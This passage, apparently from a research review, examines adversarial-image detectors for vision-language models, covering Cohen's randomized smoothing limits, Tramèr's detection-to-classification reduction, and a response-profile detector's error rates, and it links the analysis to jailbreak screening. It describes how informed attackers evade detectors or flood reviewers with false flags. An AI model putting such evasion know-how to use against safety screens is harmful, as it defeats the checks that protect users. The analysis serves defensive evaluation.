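Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture using 100,000 noisy copies, with a classifier much smaller than a vision-language model. They also trained their classifiers on noisy images, because a model that has never seen such noise may not label the copies correctly. At best, they could guarantee the correct label for 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes within a distance of 0.5, and for 12% within a distance of 3.0.

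Agreement among noisy copies therefore does little to rule out an attack with the usual budget. If 99% of a picture's noisy copies get the label "tench", every image within 0.58 of it also has the majority label "tench", but the picture could still be an attacked version of a parachute photograph 12.2 away. The copies may agree because the picture is benign or because the attacker has pushed it deep into the region labelled "tench". Even attacks made without knowledge of the screen sometimes push images that far into the wrong region. When Xing and colleagues added noise of 4/255 to images attacked with a budget of 1/255, CLIP still mislabelled 96% of them.

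An attack may fail even where the formula gives no guarantee. The formula describes the least robust classifier that fits the observed agreement, and a real model may keep its majority label over a longer distance. Finding out requires testing with attacks designed to evade the detector.

An attacker may also want the screen to flag an image, for instance to overwhelm the people who review flags. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly shorter than the guaranteed distance can leave two labels with nearly equal shares, in which case their method often declines to give a label. It also declined on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures when using 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when using 10,000.

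### Why a robust detector would be a surprising achievement

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a detector that withstands every attack up to a distance ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands every attack up to ε/2. The two tasks are therefore closely linked, even though noticing that something is wrong with an image seems easier than labeling it correctly.

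In this argument, a detector either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust for a benign image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and if, for every image within ε of $x$, it gives the correct label or rejects the image. The classifier receives an altered image $x'$ that lies at most ε/2 from $x$, and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $x'$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $x'$, search all images within ε/2 of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts.
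3. Return the label of that image.

The search must succeed, because $x$ lies within ε/2 of $x'$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find another image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of $x'$ and therefore within ε of $x$. Since the detector is robust up to ε, any label it gives that image is correct.

The classifier is probably useless in practice, because nobody knows how to search so many images efficiently. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If so, a detector that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built deserves suspicion.

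Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, most of which their developers had tested only against fixed attacks. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best then available. The claim for feature squeezing, for example, implied 67% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks of length 0.5, while the best classifier he compared it with reached 54%. But passing the check isn't evidence that a detector is robust. The noise test in *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two that passed, and informed attackers later defeated it.

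The check also applies to the response-profile detector. In the ablation on CIFAR-10, the detector missed 7% of images from a PGD attack that was unaware of it, with a budget of about 10/255, and wrongly flagged 5% of benign images. Suppose the underlying model also mislabels 10% of benign images. Following Tramèr, we can add the three error rates to get a total error of at most 22%. If the detector did equally well against every attack within the budget, its existence would imply a classifier with at least 78% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 5/255.

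For comparison, Tramèr's best CIFAR-10 classifier, which was adversarially trained, reached 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't claim that a small network attached to an ordinary CLIP-type model roughly matches that classifier, although these figures would imply it, and the fall in AUC under their detector-aware attacks suggests that it doesn't.

The theorem concerns the worst image an attacker could find, so a screen can fail Tramèr's check and still catch most attacks by people who don't know about it. Letting a system reject images can also double the distance over which it is robust. Tramèr found this pattern in methods with mathematical guarantees, where one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255 and a separate detector reached 37% at 8/255.

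A detector that goes far beyond this could still be genuine if large amounts of computation can make classifiers more robust. Tramèr considers this unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The proof also covers detectors that use randomness.

The theorem doesn't cover visible patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size isn't the kind of distance the proof needs. It also assumes each image has one correct label, which a free-text reply doesn't provide. To apply the theorem to jailbreaks, a researcher would first have to sort replies into fixed classes, such as refusals and harmful answers.
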